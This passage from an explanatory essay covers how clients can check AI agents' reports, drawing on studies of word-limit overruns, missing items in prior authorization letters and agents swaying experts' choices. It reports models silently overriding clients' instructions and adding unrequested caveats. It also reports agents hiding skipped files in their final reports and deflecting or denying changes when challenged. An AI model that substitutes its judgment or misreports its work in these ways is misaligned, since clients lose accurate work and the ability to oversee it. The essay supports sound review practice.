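| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.371 | 30 of 30 | 39% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.370 | 0 of 30 | 39% | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.359 | 23 of 30 | 37% | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.340 | 0 of 50 | 36% | 5.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.338 | 18 of 30 | 36% | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.307 | 4 of 30 | 33% | 5.0 |
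| Gemma 4 31B | 0.302 | 0 of 30 | 32% | 4.5 |

Breaking the limit doesn't appear to be a sign of poor analysis, since models that did so more often scored slightly higher. The top four all broke it in at least 70% of their briefs. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never broke it, came fifth and seventeenth. Across all twenty models, the rank correlation between overrun rate and score is about 0.35, though with so few models this could well be chance.

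The scoring helps the models that exceeded the word limit. Graders cut their briefs at 3,000 words, so these models earned nothing for the excess but were still graded on the full 3,000. The models that complied were often graded on far fewer words. GPT-6 Astra left 22% of the limit unused on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro left 30%. Astra scored about 0.21 per thousand graded words and Muse Spark about 0.19, so some of Muse Spark's lead may come from having more words graded.

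Writing past the length limit doesn't help a model avoid wrong moves, such as stating an unconfirmed report as fact. The seven models that never broke the limit averaged 4.3 wrong moves per brief, and the eleven that broke it more than half the time averaged 4.1. This small difference means little, because the judge model matched the experts' majority on only about two thirds of these items, but there is no sign here that the models that overran made more wrong moves.

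So the evidence favours the reply to Arvan that length is a peculiar weakness, only loosely connected to judgment. But this evidence compares models, and a client usually has one report to assess. A given model's overlong briefs might still be worse than its compliant ones. All the briefs and verdicts are public, so someone could check this.

The reply is also weaker for an agent that has tools. None of the twenty models could run a word counter. Bad counting doesn't excuse an agent that can run one and still delivers 5,000 words against a limit of 3,000. It either didn't check the length or ignored the result, which would be a fair reason to doubt how it handled the other instructions.

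A client would also be wrong to treat the right length as a sign of care. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept to the limit in all 50 briefs but missed 64% of the required items. Even Muse Spark missed 41%. Arvan's caution about the harder requirements is therefore justified for every model in the table, including those that always kept to the length limit.

### Failures that a reviewer can and can't see

Software for taking food orders gives a simple example of the difference between visible and invisible failures. *Clean Tickets, Wrong Orders* (Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that turns a customer's typed order into a kitchen ticket. When the customer asks for something that isn't on the menu, the model returns a question mark, and the system prompts the customer again. In another case, the ticket looks normal but leaves out a Coke. The kitchen has no reason to query it, because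 the only sign of the error is in what the customer typed.

Reports can fail in both ways, and a reviewer needs different things to notice each failure:

| Failure | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| The report is too long or too short | A word counter |
| A requested section is missing | The request |
| The agent changed what the client asked for | The request, compared closely with the text |
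| The report leaves out an important fact from its sources | The sources |
| The report lacks something that nobody requested but an expert would expect | Knowledge of the field |

People often commission a report because they don't have time to read the sources or don't know the field, so they are badly placed to notice the last two failures. For example, the brief that cited the right paragraph but never named the seven partner governments left out a fact from the sources. Someone who could have written the report can use an agent's draft more safely than someone who depends on it to learn the subject.

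### Missing items in letters to insurers

American health insurers often require a doctor to get approval before they will pay for a treatment. The doctor requests it in a prior authorization letter, which has to make a medical case and include the details the insurer needs to process the request. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) tested how well language models write these letters. They invented 45 cases, nine in each of five medical specialties, and had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write one letter per case, for a total of 135.

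The prompt contained the patient's details, diagnosis, requested treatment and medical history, with an instruction to write a "complete, professional" letter for direct submission to the insurance company. Awan and Raza scored each letter from 0 to 2 on six criteria: clinical accuracy, the argument that the treatment was necessary, the record of earlier treatments, anticipation of the insurer's likely objections, structural completeness and professional quality. The models averaged between 11.7 and 12.0 out of 12, and 115 of the 135 letters got full marks.

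They then looked for other items that real letters often need. For each of four such items, the table shows how many of each model's 45 letters included it.

| Item | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing code for the treatment | 0 | 22 | 23 |
| Length of time the approval should cover | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Where the patient would receive the treatment | 0 | 12 | 7 |
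| Follow-up plan | 3 | 12 | 4 |

Two thirds of the letters had no billing code, and 91% didn't say how long the approval should last. A letter missing both could still get full marks for completeness, because the first checklist covered items such as the date, the insurer's name and the signature. A reviewer who used only that checklist would have approved letters that an insurer might well have sent back.

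The prompt didn't name these missing items, so leaving them out mostly reflects a lack of professional knowledge rather than a failure to follow instructions, though one could argue that "complete" covers them. An omission may also be better than a guess. For example, the prompt didn't say where treatment would take place, so a model that named a clinic could have been inventing it. The best letter would have marked the gap for the doctor to fill. Awan and Raza checked only whether an item was present, so some of the billing codes in the letters could be wrong.

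The models did supply some things that the prompt left out. Awan and Raza deliberately didn't tell them each insurer's grounds for refusal, such as a rule that the patient must first have tried cheaper drugs. In the 16 cases with a rule of this kind, Claude's letter fully addressed it in 15, Gemini's in 14 and GPT-4o's in 8. A client therefore can't assume that a model either has or lacks the expertise to fill in an incomplete request.

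The models are old now, the cases are invented, and nobody sent the letters to an insurer, so the study doesn't show how many would have been refused. Matching software did the first scoring, and the manual audit that followed looked only for scores that were too low, so some of the near-perfect scores may be too high. Awan and Raza found no invented clinical facts, but they checked only five letters in full detail.

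### Changed instructions

An agent can also change what the client asked for without saying so. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 lawful business tasks from 12 areas of work, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated or writing a personnel policy. The models could suggest changes if they kept them clearly separate from the main draft. AlShikh counted a silent override whenever a model weakened or altered an instruction without flagging the change.

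Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models combined. Among those 13, Gemini 4 Neon (13.8%) and GPT-6.2 Sol (12.4%) had the highest rates, and the remaining eleven averaged about 4.5%. The two Claude rates may be slightly low because they count all 145 tasks, including those with incomplete results. Among tasks with complete results, the rates are 46.3% for Opus and 35.8% for Fable, which implies that about 11 and 25 results are missing, respectively.

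The gap was widest in personnel work, where the Claude models changed instructions 66.7% of the time and the other models 5.1%. In legal work both rates were higher, at 70.8% and 19.9%. Each area has only about twelve tasks, so its figures are much less certain than the totals.

The overall difference is far too large to be chance, but it depends on what counts as an override. If a client asks for a harsh contract clause and the model adds a warning to it, readers may disagree about whether the warning is useful or weakens the clause. A strict definition would raise the rate most for models that add many caveats. The difference also depends on the choice of tasks, since a set with many harsh clauses and strict policies gives a cautious model more occasions to object. The 42.8% rate on these 145 tasks may not apply to ordinary office work.

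AlShikh also challenged the Claude models over 65 of the overrides, in four-turn conversations. In 75.4% of cases the model admitted to substituting its own judgment, and in 20.0% it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats. The admissions are weak evidence about why the model made the change. A few days earlier, Drew Breunig had written in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (2026) that a model's apology "isn't evidence of anything", in response to users who accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their machine-learning projects. A model that is repeatedly accused may confess whether or not the confession is accurate. Comparing the draft with the instruction is a much better way to establish that something changed.

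A hidden change can also come from a model's developer. Breunig writes that Anthropic had planned to limit its model Claude Fable 5's help with AI research through safeguards that users couldn't see, but reversed the decision after criticism. That case concerned AI research, so it doesn't explain the results on contracts and personnel policies.

AlShikh has a commercial interest in the comparison as a co-founder of Writer, which sells AI to businesses and competes with Anthropic for customers. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Writer launches major agentic AI improvements with Palmyra X6 flagship model* (2026) covered the launch of Writer's flagship model. AlShikh's interest is a good reason for someone without a stake to repeat the test, though it doesn't make the results wrong. The study appeared on 2 December 2026, and there is no known replication or reply from Anthropic yet.

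The study tests whether models change the content of an instruction, not whether they meet requirements on length or depth. A model could reproduce every negotiated term and still write twice as much as the client wanted. Still, a changed term is as easy to miss as an omission, because the draft reads well either way, but the client needs only the original instruction to find it.

### What a commissioning expert can do

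The first step is to write requirements that someone can check. Instead of asking for a complete letter, a doctor could ask for the billing code, the period of approval, the place of treatment and a follow-up plan, with "not in the records" wherever information is missing. Awan and Raza didn't test such a prompt, but it should help because current models rarely leave out items on a short list. Even if the agent misses one, an assistant with no medical training could spot the gap.

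A program should check word counts, preferably before the report reaches the client. This is the best-tested of the remedies, as the 75-word system shows, but a client shouldn't take "passed all checks" as a judgment on the content.

It also makes sense to ask the agent what it left out. The most useful answer is a list of every requested item, with the heading under which the report covers it or the reason it doesn't. A reader can quickly check each entry, unlike a general assurance that the report is complete. None of the studies described here tests whether such lists are accurate, and agents that skipped files often hid this in their final reports. The list also can't include what the agent never found.

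For depth, spot checks have to run in both directions. Most people start from a claim in the report and look up its source, which can expose an invented or distorted claim but not an omission. To find omissions, the reviewer should pick an important passage in the sources and look for it in the report. If the report omits a share $q$ of the items that matter, a check of $k$ items chosen at random finds at least one gap with probability

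$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^k$$

A typical *MA-Bench* brief failed about 54% of its required items, so five checks would almost certainly reveal a problem. If a report omits only 5% of them, ten checks would find a gap 40% of the time. Spot checks can therefore expose a poor report, but passing them doesn't show that a report is good. These estimates assume that the reviewer can recognise what matters, and nobody has measured how well spot checks work on agents' reports.

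Reviewers should also write down what they expect to find before they read the draft, because an agent can strongly influence an expert's judgement. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a randomized trial in which fifty specialists in estimating cause and effect analysed data with an AI agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis, a coin flip the specialists didn't know about decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

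The trial suggests that an expert who reads the agent's version first may come to accept its account of what matters. Making a list beforehand would at least preserve the expert's own view, but the trial tested neither this remedy nor whether experts notice omissions. Following the agent wasn't a mistake in the trial, because both options were defensible.

This checking is worthwhile only if it takes less time than doing the work. According to Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, a planning team needs a week or more to write one of the military briefs, so spending a day checking and repairing a draft could still save several days. A letter to an insurer leaves much less time to save. Awan and Raza estimate that a doctor could review a model's draft in 5 to 10 minutes instead of spending 20 to 30 minutes writing the letter. But they didn't time anyone, and the 5 to 10 minutes would have to include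 finding the missing billing code.
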